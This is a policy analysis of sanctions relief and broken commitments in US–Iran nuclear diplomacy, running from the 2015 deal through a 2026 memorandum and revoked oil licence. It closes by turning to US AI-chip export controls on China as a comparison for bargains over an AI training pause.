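| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model, all at Natanz | 10 years |
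| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow | No uranium, and at most 1,044 centrifuges | 15 years |
| Plutonium | No extraction from spent fuel and no new heavy-water reactors | 15 years |
| Making of centrifuge rotors | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |
| Work on weapon design, such as simulating nuclear explosions | Banned | No end date |

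Iran had about 15,400 of the oldest centrifuges installed in the main hall at Natanz in late 2013, so the cut was large. It stored the surplus machines at the same site, under IAEA monitoring. It also had to remove the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak and fill the vessel's openings with concrete. The reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year.

Inspectors could visit the declared plant at Natanz every day, but getting into undeclared sites, including military ones, could take up to 24 days. The IAEA would explain its concern and ask for access, and Iran had 14 days to satisfy the agency. If that failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, its three European partners and the European Union could together outvote Iran,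 Russia and China.

### What Iran received, and when

The relief followed a calendar, with different legal acts at each stage.

| Date | United Nations and European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2015 | The EU adopts its repeal, to take effect later | The president issues waivers, to take effect later |
| 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirms Iran's main steps | The UN terminates its earlier sanctions resolutions, and the EU terminates most economic sanctions | The waivers take effect, and the president revokes four executive orders and part of a fifth |
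| 18 October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA finds all of Iran's nuclear material peaceful | UN limits on missile-related trade end, and the EU lifts most of what remains | The administration asks Congress to repeal the sanctions laws |
| 18 October 2025 | The Security Council closes the case, and the EU lifts the rest | No further step |

Under a waiver, a sanctions law stays in force but officials do not apply it. The American waivers lasted between 30 days and a year, depending on the law, so a president had to keep signing new ones. A president could end the relief without a vote in Congress or a finding that Iran had cheated, and could restore the revoked executive orders by signing new ones.

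The relief was also narrower than it looked. The United States lifted sanctions on foreigners who traded with Iran, but still barred its own citizens and companies from doing so without a licence. It promised licences for a few things, chiefly passenger aircraft, carpets and food.

Iran had to act first, and its steps took longer to undo than the American ones. On 28 December 2015, nearly three weeks before it received any of the main sanctions relief, it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It could reinstall stored centrifuges fairly quickly, but rebuilding the stockpile meant enriching uranium again, and the old Arak reactor core could not be restored. The United States could reverse its own concessions with a signature.

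In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders, warning that a future president could cancel the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". According to Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions at the State Department, Iranian negotiators asked what would happen if a Republican won the next election. American officials replied that foreign policy tends to continue from one president to the next, and that the rest of the world would blame the United States if it left the deal.

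The text of the 2015 deal shows that the European Union and the United States could offer Iran little assurance that sanctions would stay lifted. The European Union promised not to reimpose its sanctions. The United States promised "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, and its administration, acting "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", promised not to reimpose sanctions. Iran stated in the same paragraph that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying in whole or in part.

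### How snapback worked

The powers worried that Russia or China would use its veto to protect Iran if it cheated. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, solved this by reversing what the Council had to vote on. The full procedure, called snapback, went as follows:

1. A party that believed another was breaking the deal took its complaint to the joint commission, which had 15 days to settle it.
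2. If it failed, foreign ministers had another 15 days. A board of three advisers could give a non-binding opinion alongside the ministers or instead of them.
3. The commission had up to five days to consider that opinion.
4. If still dissatisfied, the complaining party could tell the Security Council that there had been "significant non-performance".
5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the lifting of sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
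6. If the resolution failed, the old UN sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The process took about 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. Since any permanent member could veto a resolution to continue relief, the United States, Britain and France could each bring the sanctions back alone. The restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed under the deal. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025 with the resolution endorsing the deal, and Britain, France and Germany used it shortly before then.

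This was a strong guarantee against cheating by Iran, but it gave Iran no equivalent protection. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the same commission and go through the same steps, but taking the matter to the Security Council would only have restored UN sanctions on Iran. Iran's only real remedy was to restart its nuclear programme, which would have given its opponents a reason to punish it.

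### What the relief delivered

Iran's oil exports roughly doubled from the interim cap, to more than two million barrels a day by 2017, and its economy grew by 13.4% in 2016, mostly because of oil and gas. Iran also regained access to money frozen abroad. Jack Lew, the American treasury secretary, had estimated in 2015 that Iran would be able to freely use about $50 billion of its more than $100 billion in reserves. Much of the rest was committed to Chinese projects or tied up in bad loans.

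Banking recovered much less. Large European banks had paid billions of dollars in American fines for breaking sanctions, and most still refused Iranian business after January 2016. The remaining ban on American involvement made dollar transactions difficult. Banks also worried about dealing unknowingly with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that owns businesses across Iran and was still under sanctions for other reasons.

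American officials had encouraged that fear. Nephew wrote that the earlier strategy aimed to make the Guards and Iran "inseparable concepts", so that companies would avoid even legal trade. He later doubted that this had been worth it. The Obama administration sent officials to explain the new rules to businesses, but a bank's lawyers had little reason to accept the risk for a small market when sanctions relief might end after the next American election.

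The deal showed the gap between promised and usable relief. A buyer could load Iranian oil onto a tanker as soon as the sanctions ended, but a factory needed loans and insurance for years ahead. Khamenei complained that restrictions on banking and on bringing money home persisted, and accused the United States of working to prevent Iran from benefiting. Pauly found that American officials were trying to help Iran benefit, but some Iranian companies still couldn't get loans.

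### The case against the deal

Critics objected most to the expiry dates. From the eighth year Iran could start making parts for advanced centrifuges, from the tenth it could install more machines, and after the fifteenth it could enrich uranium to any level and keep any amount of it. The JCPOA's own preface refers to an eventual commercial enrichment programme. These critics argued that the powers had traded permanent leverage for a delay, and that Iran would emerge richer, with better centrifuges and international approval.

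Defenders replied that some duties had no end date, including the ban on weapon-design work and Iran's ordinary obligations to the IAEA, and that every military and economic option would still exist in 2031. These are fair points, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a future president who threatened sanctions again would have to rebuild the coalition from scratch against a more advanced programme. The stronger reply is that without a deal Iran was already two or three months from having enough uranium for a bomb, and nobody had shown that it would accept permanent limits.

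Critics also complained that the deal left out too much. Rex Tillerson, President Trump's first secretary of state, said it dealt with "a very small slice of Iran's threats". The deal did not restrict missile development. The UN resolution only called on Iran to avoid work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, for up to eight years, and its limits on arms sales ran for five years. The deal also did not cover Iran's support for armed groups in Lebanon, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, which worried Israel and the Gulf states at least as much as enrichment did.

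Leaving these out was deliberate, and if Pauly is right about separating demands, it was necessary, because settling every dispute would have required Iran to give up most of its foreign policy. Narrowing the demand made the deal easier to reach, but it also made the deal easier to abandon, because American politicians who cared mainly about missiles or Hezbollah had no reason to defend it. Pauly says less about this drawback.

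Critics also argued that relief would pay for conduct the deal did not cover. It surely paid for some of it, since money is interchangeable and Iran's government controls the oil income. Defenders answered that Iran had urgent needs at home and could freely use only about half of its reserves. However, any sanctions relief worth having will strengthen the government that receives it, so a coalition that cannot tolerate this can rely only on punishment.

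Trump also demanded immediate access to any site, and critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. At the Parchin military site, for example, the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives in a large steel chamber. When inspectors got into the building in September 2015, the chamber was gone and they saw signs of recent refurbishment. But their samples still contradicted Iran's claim that it had only stored chemicals there. Delay can therefore give a country time to destroy much of the evidence, though perhaps not all of it.

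In January 2018 Israeli agents stole about 55,000 pages of Iranian nuclear files from a Tehran warehouse. That April, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them as proof that Iran had lied about its past nuclear work and could not be trusted. The files described a plan to build five warheads. Pauly compared the published documents with what the IAEA and American intelligence had reported before the deal, and found more detail but few surprises. The main surprises were the scale of foreign help and a tunnel complex for shaping uranium metal, which Iran had nearly finished in 2003 but never equipped. The files showed no breach of the 2015 limits, but they did show that Iran had kept its designs, which supports the worry about what it might do when those limits ended.

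### The withdrawal

Trump had called the agreement the "worst deal ever" during his campaign, but at first he renewed the sanctions waivers on his advisers' recommendation. In October 2017 he refused to certify to Congress that the sanctions relief was proportionate to the steps Iran had taken. His refusal gave Congress a fast way to reimpose sanctions, but Congress did not use it. In January 2018 he set conditions for staying in the agreement: immediate inspections, an end to the expiry dates, a guarantee that Iran would never come close to a weapon, and severe sanctions on missile work.

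Britain, France and Germany spent months trying to satisfy Trump with a supplementary agreement. A State Department official said afterwards that they "got close". On 8 May 2018, four days before an important waiver ran out, Trump announced that the United States would stop implementing the deal and restore all the sanctions it had lifted. He predicted that Iran would eventually want a new and lasting agreement.

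Iran had not given Trump legal grounds to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018) notes that every IAEA report since January 2016 had documented Iran's compliance, and that Brian Hook, a senior State Department official, confirmed it in March 2018. Iran had twice exceeded the limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and had exported the excess both times. The administration did not use the deal's dispute procedure, which would have raised the question of what evidence it had of a violation.

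The JCPOA contained no withdrawal clause, and both the Obama and Trump administrations regarded it as a political commitment that did not legally bind the United States. European diplomats argued that the Security Council's resolution had made it binding, but they had no court or penalty to enforce that view.

The other parties stayed in the deal, as Iran's negotiators had counted on. Kahl recalled that the Iranians expected the United States to be isolated if it defected, and politically it largely was. But the isolation did the United States little harm, because secondary sanctions forced European companies to choose between Iranian and American customers, and a company with both would nearly always choose the American ones. The European governments kept their promise to lift sanctions but could not make their companies trade with Iran.

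In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company in Paris designed to allow trade with Iran without any bank having to send money into or out of the country. If a French firm sold medicine to Iran and a German firm bought Iranian pistachios, the German firm would pay the French one through INSTEX. A matching body in Tehran would have the Iranian medicine importer pay the pistachio exporter.

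The scheme could balance only if Iran sold enough to Europe, and without oil Iran sold very little there. INSTEX also handled only medical supplies and other humanitarian goods, which American sanctions already allowed in principle. It completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the American withdrawal. In May 2019 the United States stopped exempting the remaining buyers of Iranian oil from sanctions, and Rouhani announced that Iran would reduce its compliance in stages. In July Iran exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and then the 3.67% enrichment limit, enriching to about 4.5%. It resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, and produced some uranium metal. Pauly reads the steps as counterpressure, since Iran could have reversed most of them if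 sanctions relief had resumed. Iran's engineers also gained knowledge that no later agreement could remove.

Pauly treats these years as a test of whether economic pain alone produces concessions. Iran made concessions in 2013–15, when it was exporting just over a million barrels of oil a day. In 2020 exports fell below half a million, yet Iran was expanding its nuclear programme. This is good evidence that severe sanctions don't produce concessions by themselves. It is less clear that the broken promise explains the difference, because the demands had also grown, and Iran might have refused them even if it had trusted Washington completely. After withdrawing, the Trump administration had a list of twelve demands, covering missiles and regional conduct, and its new national security adviser, John Bolton, had recently called for an end to the Islamic Republic.

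### What could have made leaving costlier

When talks about reviving the deal began in 2021, Iran asked for a written commitment that no later US president would abandon it. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". A treaty would not have met the demand either. A treaty did not have the two-thirds support it needed in the Senate in 2015, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

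Repealing the sanctions laws early would have helped somewhat. The JCPOA put this off until its eighth year, and even then it required the administration only to ask Congress for repeal. With the laws gone, Trump would have had to persuade Congress to pass new ones or rely on emergency powers. Those powers are broad, so repeal would have slowed him more than stopped him, and Congress did not have the votes for it in 2015 anyway. Longer waivers would have helped less. Because the actual waivers were short, the president had to decide every few months whether to keep a deal he disliked, and each deadline gave the deal's opponents an occasion to campaign against it.

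Another way to protect the agreement would have been to give more American companies a stake in it. Because the general ban on trade with Iran stayed in place, few American companies earned anything from the agreement or had reason to lobby for it. Aircraft makers were the main exception. Opening more of the market would have given more companies a reason to defend the agreement, but it would also have required the Obama administration to lift sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons, which it had promised Congress and its allies not to do.

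The parties could also have protected existing business. Resolution 2231 shielded contracts from retroactive punishment if UN sanctions returned, but not if American sanctions did. A determined president could still have broken a promise of two years' notice, but doing so would have been a separate and visible violation. A payment channel would have been more likely to work if the Europeans had built it in 2016, used state-owned banks that did no business in the United States, and passed oil revenue through it from the start.

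The most direct remedy was to make each side's concessions equally reversible. Iran could have shipped out its uranium in batches, each in exchange for a block of released funds or a permanent repeal of sanctions. Or Russia could have held the uranium in trust and agreed to return it if the United States reimposed sanctions without a finding by the IAEA. Either arrangement would have made withdrawal less attractive to the United States. But the second would also have left Iran closer to a bomb whenever the deal broke down, even if Iran had provoked the breakdown, and so shortened the year of warning that the Americans wanted most. Obama's negotiators got that year by having Iran move first, in return for waivers that Iran could only hope the next president would renew.

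## Iran since 2018: renewed sanctions, war and the 2026 oil licence

The United States and Iran kept negotiating after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018. Diplomats tried to revive it in 2021 and 2022 and to negotiate a new one in 2025. In June 2026 the two presidents signed a preliminary agreement to end a war, which gave Iran some immediate sanctions relief through a licence to sell oil. The US Treasury revoked the licence after 16 days.

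### From renewed sanctions to war

Under its "maximum pressure" policy, the first Trump administration restored the old sanctions and gave many of them a second legal basis. In April 2019 it listed the Revolutionary Guards as a foreign terrorist organisation, and it later placed Iran's central bank and national oil company under counterterrorism sanctions. Obama's negotiators had worked to separate the nuclear sanctions from the others, and these measures linked them again. A later president who wanted to lift the nuclear sanctions would also have to explain to Congress why the same bodies no longer deserved punishment for terrorism.

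President Biden's administration tried to revive the 2015 deal in talks that began in Vienna in April 2021. Iranian diplomats refused to meet the Americans, so European diplomats carried messages between them. By March 2022 the negotiators had agreed on most of a text. Iran still wanted assurance that the next president would not leave the deal again, which Biden could not give. It also wanted the United States to take the Revolutionary Guards off the terrorism list and the IAEA to close an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The talks stalled that September. Iran demanded the assurance because the United States had broken its promise in 2018, but the dispute over the uranium traces would have been an obstacle anyway.

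Iran kept enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kg at that level by June 2025, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Each year, Iran would have had to give up more to return to the 2015 limits, and distrust was growing too.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and opened talks with Iran in April. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching to 3.67%, then said a day later that it must stop enriching altogether. On 13 June, two days before a planned sixth round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iranians who opposed negotiating could then point out that talks had not protected the country. But Iran had not accepted the American demands, so the strikes do not show that the United States would have attacked Iran even if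 it had complied.

Britain, France and Germany could still restore UN sanctions through snapback until 18 October 2025, and they began the procedure on 28 August. They offered to postpone the sanctions' return for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for new inspections, but the three countries considered the plan insufficient. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes in the Security Council on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

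Iran had gone far beyond the limits of the 2015 deal, so the Europeans had grounds to act. Iran answered that it had kept to those limits until the United States left and European trade failed to arrive. Russia and China called the procedure invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. The three European governments would have lost the power to restore sanctions if they had waited for the talks to develop, so its expiry date pushed them towards using it.

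Some room for a deal may have remained. In February 2026, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Iran still called its right to enrich non-negotiable and demanded an end to the sanctions reimposed since 2018. But Iranian officials had suggested that it might hand over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and accept zero enrichment under a consortium arrangement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, so nobody found out whether this would become a firm offer.

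Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but the strait remained a problem. The United States urgently wanted shipping through it restored, which gave Iran leverage that it had lacked in 2015.

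### The Islamabad memorandum

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June, with Pakistan as mediator. Its 14 paragraphs, reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), declare the war over, provide for reopening the strait and allow 60 days to negotiate a final deal. An American official read the terms to reporters, and the transcript in Axios' *READ* (2026) matches NPR's copy almost word for word. The two governments' later disputes were therefore almost entirely about how to interpret the text.

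The United States made promises on three different timescales:

| Subject | American promise | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports | Waivers for sales and for related banking, insurance and transport | On signing, until sanctions end |
| Blockade | Complete removal | Starting on signing, finished within 30 days |
| New sanctions | None | Until the final deal |
| Frozen Iranian funds | Full use of the money | When the parties carry out the memorandum, by procedures still to be agreed |
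| Existing sanctions | An end to all of them | On a schedule to be agreed in the final deal |
| Reconstruction | A plan worth at least $300 billion, with regional partners | Details to be agreed in the final deal |

The oil promise was the firmest. The Treasury would issue waivers "immediately upon the signing of this MoU, and until the termination of sanctions", with no expiry date or exceptions. While the talks lasted, the United States would impose no new sanctions and Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was.

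The promise about existing sanctions was much larger and vaguer. The United States undertook to "terminate all types of sanctions", including those of the UN, but "in an agreed upon schedule as part of the final deal". This went well beyond the 2015 deal, which had left sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights in place. It was also harder for the president to deliver. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a legal analysis of the Treasury's actions, points out that only Congress could carry it out in full. The law firm Steptoe added that the 2015 law on congressional review might apply to the memorandum and restrict some relief while Congress examined it.

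The order of steps in the memorandum favoured Iran more than in the interim agreement of 2013, which kept the main oil sanctions in place during negotiations. The memorandum lifted them at the start. Talks on a final deal would begin only once the parties had started to carry out the clauses on the ceasefire, the blockade, the strait, oil and frozen funds. Iran reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dispose of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. The parties had yet to settle how and when Iran would do this, and they promised only to discuss enrichment itself.

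Early relief made sense for Iran, which had already lost one set of promised benefits and would now lose less if the United States backed out again. The drawback for Washington, according to the Associated Press report *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), was that it had given up a major source of leverage before the nuclear talks began. The report also quoted Trump as saying that if he came to dislike the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them, dropping bombs".

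Nobody had the job of settling disputes. The parties agreed to set up "an executive mechanism" to monitor the deal, but did not decide who would sit on it or what would happen if it found a breach. The 2015 deal had at least provided a commission to hear complaints and a timetable for handling them.

The United States and Iran disagreed within days. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Vice President J. D. Vance announced inspectors would return, while Iran's foreign ministry said it would cooperate only within existing safeguards and Iranian law. Vance also said the United States and Qatar would control Iran's unfrozen money, which could buy American corn, soybeans and wheat. An Iranian ambassador replied that Iran alone would decide how to spend it.

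The text's terms on the frozen funds favour Iran, since they allowed payments to anyone Iran's central bank chose. But they left the release procedures to later talks, so the United States could delay without openly breaking the agreement. Reuters' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) notes that the frozen assets included $6 billion in Qatari accounts, and that Qatar said on 30 June it had not transferred the money. American officials had presented the arrangement as more conditional from the start. In remarks carried by Iran Herald's *US-Iran peace talks*, one said that sanctions relief would grow as Iran cooperated on its nuclear programme and stopped funding armed groups.

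### What the oil licence allowed

The Treasury kept the oil promise through a general licence, which lets anyone who meets its terms do business that sanctions would otherwise forbid, without applying first. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, issued *General License X* on 21 June, valid until 21 August.

The licence covered the production, sale and delivery of Iranian crude oil, petroleum products and petrochemicals, along with services such as insurance, crewing and repairs. It also covered tankers under sanctions, which Iran relies on to ship its oil. Americans could import the oil, and buyers could pay for it in dollars. The difficulty of using dollars had been one of Iran's main complaints after 2016.

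But the licence did not cover dealings with the Revolutionary Guards. OFAC had suspended its general terrorism regulations for these oil deals, but not its separate rules on foreign terrorist organisations, and the licence gave no protection from the criminal law against materially supporting such organisations. The Guards are heavily involved in Iran's oil industry, and OFAC has designated the national oil company as their agent or affiliate. Ships leaving the Gulf might also have to deal with the Persian Gulf Strait Authority, an Iranian body that regulates traffic through Hormuz. OFAC had sanctioned it in May and warned that anyone cooperating with it might be supporting the Guards. A shipowner could therefore have permission to carry Iranian oil and still risk prosecution for arranging the ship's passage.

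The licence also left in place several US statutes that require sanctions on foreign companies doing certain kinds of business with Iran's energy industry. The secretary of state could have waived these sanctions, but Just Security found no indication that he had. British and European sanctions also remained because the United States, unlike in 2015, had not coordinated the relief with other governments.

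Companies had further reasons to hesitate. *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum of Understanding*, the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, warned that OFAC could revoke the licence at any time. It added that sixty days might not be enough to find trustworthy partners, ship the oil and settle the payments, that victims of terrorism might sue, and that Congress might investigate. The firm also cited General License H as a reason for caution. That licence let foreign subsidiaries of American companies trade with Iran in 2016, but OFAC revoked it after the 2018 withdrawal, with only a short period to wind down business.

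These warnings do not show how far companies held back from buying oil. Law firms have an interest in stressing risk, and WilmerHale also encouraged clients to look for opportunities. Even if companies had used the licence fully, Iran could not have gained much in 16 days. Iran earned more than $46 billion from oil exports in 2024, or about $2 billion every 16 days, mostly from Chinese buyers who ignored the sanctions and paid below market prices. If the licence had let Iran charge 10% more for the same oil, Iran would have gained about $200 million over the 16 days.

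Chips would be even harder to sell under such a licence. A company deciding whether to build a data centre needs to know it can get chips, spare parts and software for years, so a permit that might end in two months would be little use.

### The revocation

On 7 July attackers hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States blamed Iran, launched air strikes and revoked the licence. Just Security reports that the air strikes came before the revocation, while ANI's *Iran condemns US revocation of oil sanctions waiver* suggests that the Treasury revoked the licence first. The law firm Reed Smith describes the revocation as an immediate response to the tanker attacks.

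OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) gave companies ten days, until 17 July, to finish business that the old licence had allowed. They could not buy or load any more oil, and had to put any payment to a sanctioned seller into a blocked account in the United States. For example, a tanker that had loaded Iranian oil on 5 July could still deliver it the following week, but the national oil company could not use the money. Iran would lose income from oil it had already shipped, and the buyer might face a lawsuit for failing to pay.

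OFAC also announced new sanctions on 10, 14 and 15 July. According to Just Security, they targeted some ships and companies doing the kinds of business the licence had covered. Its analysts suggested that a future licence should come with waivers of the statutory sanctions, a clear policy of not prosecuting companies over dealings with the Guards, and a promise of a longer wind-down period. They still doubted that any such licence would work unless Iran changed its behaviour and diplomacy made progress.

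Quick revocation had a purpose, because a threat to punish attacks on shipping is weak if it takes two months to carry out, and the Treasury could respond the same day. But the Treasury could have stopped new sales without blocking payment for oil that Iran had delivered while the licence was in force. This would have preserved the penalty for future conduct and made any later licence easier to trust.

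### Who broke the bargain

The American account begins with attacks on three commercial vessels, which US Central Command called "a clear violation of the ceasefire". American officials called Iran's conduct in the strait "wholly unacceptable". Trump declared the agreement over and said that Iranian officials did not honour the deals they negotiated.

Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a "gross violation" of the oil clause, less than 20 days after the signing. It said Iran had tried in good faith to meet its obligations, and the United States had already broken several of its own, both directly and through Israel's attacks in Lebanon. Iran said the ships it fired on had tried to use an unauthorised route.

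The argument about the route came from the wording of the memorandum. Iran had promised to "make arrangements using its best efforts for the safe passage of commercial vessels", free of charge for 60 days. Iran took this as recognition of its right to manage the strait. The United States and the Gulf states thought it only required Iran to help ships through. The phrase "make arrangements" does suggest some role for Iran, and the same paragraph left the strait's future administration to talks between Iran and Oman. But firing on merchant ships, whichever route they took, is hard to reconcile with a promise to use best efforts to keep them safe.

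The American position also has a weakness, because the oil clause did not allow the United States to withdraw the waivers over a dispute about shipping. Washington would have to argue that Iran's breach released the United States from its promise. That principle is reasonable, but someone has to decide whether the breach happened and how serious it was, and the parties had not yet created the body that might have done so. Iran also had grounds in the text for its complaint about Lebanon, because the memorandum ended military operations there and both sides claimed in it to speak for their allies. Israel had not signed it and had already refused to withdraw.

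The attacks on shipping were probably the clearest breach before the licence ended. But the delay over frozen funds and the fighting in Lebanon gave Iran grounds to say it was not getting what it had bargained for.

### The talks up to December 2026

After July, Iran demanded much of its relief in advance. On 8 August Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, listed what the United States must do before the strait could reopen. Torbati, Nikounazar and Boxerman (2026), in *Iran Issues List of Demands, Complicating Efforts to Reopen Strait*, reported that he wanted it to:

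- end its blockade and its sanctions;
- withdraw its forces from around Iran;
- pay war reparations and release Iran's frozen assets;
- stop threatening Iran and end attacks on its allies.

Holland and Bogage (2026) described Iran's demands as largely in line with the June memorandum, which is broadly true of their content but not their timing. In June, Iran had agreed to reopen the strait immediately and wait for a final deal to end most sanctions. It now wanted the sanctions lifted before it reopened the strait. Two days later Trump responded with a new demand, that Iran pay compensation for people killed in wars, attacks and protests. The 60 days for reaching a final deal ended on 17 August without one.

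Later that month, the Revolutionary Guards repeated that the strait would stay closed until the United States ended the blockade, removed sanctions and paid compensation (Hafezi and Choukeir, 2026). By September, Iran had sent Washington seven conditions through intermediaries, including an end to the war, the blockade and sanctions on oil sales, according to Geo News' *Iran's seven conditions to open Hormuz Strait revealed* (2026).

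The two governments resumed contact at the UN General Assembly in late September. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, exchanged messages through mediators with Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026) reported that neither side had changed its position. An American official told The Jerusalem Post (*Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*) that Trump would be flexible about sanctions if the nuclear talks advanced, but that there would be no deal that excluded the nuclear issues.

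One proposed framework was meant to bring the two sides' steps closer together. Under it, according to Free Press Journal's *US-Iran Peace Deal Framework Proposes Uranium Transfer*, Iran would transfer or dilute its enriched uranium, the strait would reopen within seven days, the United States would ease sanctions, and China might act as guarantor. At the end of October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iran Names Its Nuclear Deal Terms* (2026) reported a narrower demand from Araghchi, who said Iran's conditions included lifting the sanctions imposed since the memorandum and reducing American forces in the region.

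The order of steps remained a problem. On 3 November a senior Iranian official said that nuclear talks could start only after the United States had met Iran's conditions for reopening the strait (Hafezi, 2026, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*). American forces had struck Iran's Qeshm island the night before, and the Guards said they had shot down an American drone. A few days later Trump suggested that diplomacy might still prevent another round of major fighting.

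In early December Iran still described the June memorandum as a possible starting point. Araghchi told a conference in Doha that Iran's demands were the ones in that text and that some overlapped with American demands, as reported in Xinhua's *Araghchi estime que la voie diplomatique reste possible* (2026). In an interview covered by Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he said that Iran did not trust the United States. He said Washington could earn that trust by meeting the seven demands, or take smaller confidence-building steps so that the two sides could begin technical talks about them.

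### Distrust and incompatible aims

Despite its distrust, Iran signed the memorandum with the president who had abandoned the 2015 agreement and had since attacked Iran twice. This suggests that one broken promise does not make further bargaining impossible. But Iran was under blockade and recovering from a war, so it had strong reasons to accept a doubtful promise.

The broken promise seems to have affected Iran's terms more than its willingness to talk. In 2013 Iran accepted limited relief while it negotiated. In 2022 it wanted protection against a reversal by the next US president. In June 2026 it secured oil waivers at the start, and in August it demanded an end to sanctions before it would reopen the strait. This pattern is consistent with a government that doubts it will receive relief promised for later.

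A government that thinks it has a strong bargaining position might do the same. The closure of Hormuz hurt oil importers around the world, so Iran may have asked for more because it expected to get it. Araghchi's public complaints about trust don't show which explanation is right, since they also help Iran blame the United States. No records of what Iran's leaders said to each other in 2026 have been published, so nobody can make the kind of comparison that Pauly made with Saddam's recordings.

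Incompatible aims better explain why the truce collapsed. The fighting in July began over control of the strait, and Iran could have believed every American promise about sanctions and still wanted that control. The same is true of enrichment, which the United States had tried to end in 2025 and Iran called a right. Israel's presence in Lebanon depended on a government outside the agreement. Trump had also suggested at times that the war might topple Iran's government, which no sanctions relief would make acceptable to its leaders.

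The two explanations overlap, however. Control of the strait gives Iran money and status, and also a way to retaliate if the United States breaks another promise. A more trusting government might have been more willing to give it up. A trusted guarantor might therefore reduce the dispute without settling it. The proposed framework, with China as guarantor, could have tested this, but the parties had not adopted it by early December.

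Poor drafting also contributed. Mohanad Hage Ali, an analyst at the Carnegie Middle East Centre, told Reuters that the memorandum's vagueness reflected how difficult the issues were. The negotiators may have had to choose between vague terms and no agreement. But they could have named someone to rule on shipping routes without deciding who would control the strait in the long run. That might have kept a quarrel over a few ships from ending the oil relief.

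The memorandum also put shipping, Lebanon, nuclear work and every kind of sanction into one bargain, which is the opposite of what Pauly recommends. Iran lost its oil licence because of a fight over shipping, before the nuclear talks had produced anything. Similarly, if a coalition licensed chips to China in return for joining a pause, and then revoked the licences over a clash near Taiwan, China would lose its reward for reasons unrelated to AI training.

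## How chip controls on China have been imposed and eased

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has tightened the controls several times and also eased them, once only three months after imposing a new restriction. None of the main steps came with a published condition that China's government could meet to end the controls. After one easing, an official linked it to Chinese exports of rare earths, though a colleague had earlier ruled out such a trade.

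| Date | American step | Official reason | Chinese government action named as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for top AI chips and many chipmaking tools | Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses | None |
| October 2023 | More chips covered, along with Chinese companies' branches abroad | Closing loopholes | None |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 chip | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | None at the time |
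| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology | Rare earth exports, according to one official |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% of their revenue from such sales | A share for the US government | None |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case, with a 25% payment | American leadership in AI | None |
| November 2026 | Licences required for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Stopping circumvention | None |
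| December 2026 | Congress close to banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least 18 months | Keeping the best chips from China | None |

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said China was using such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

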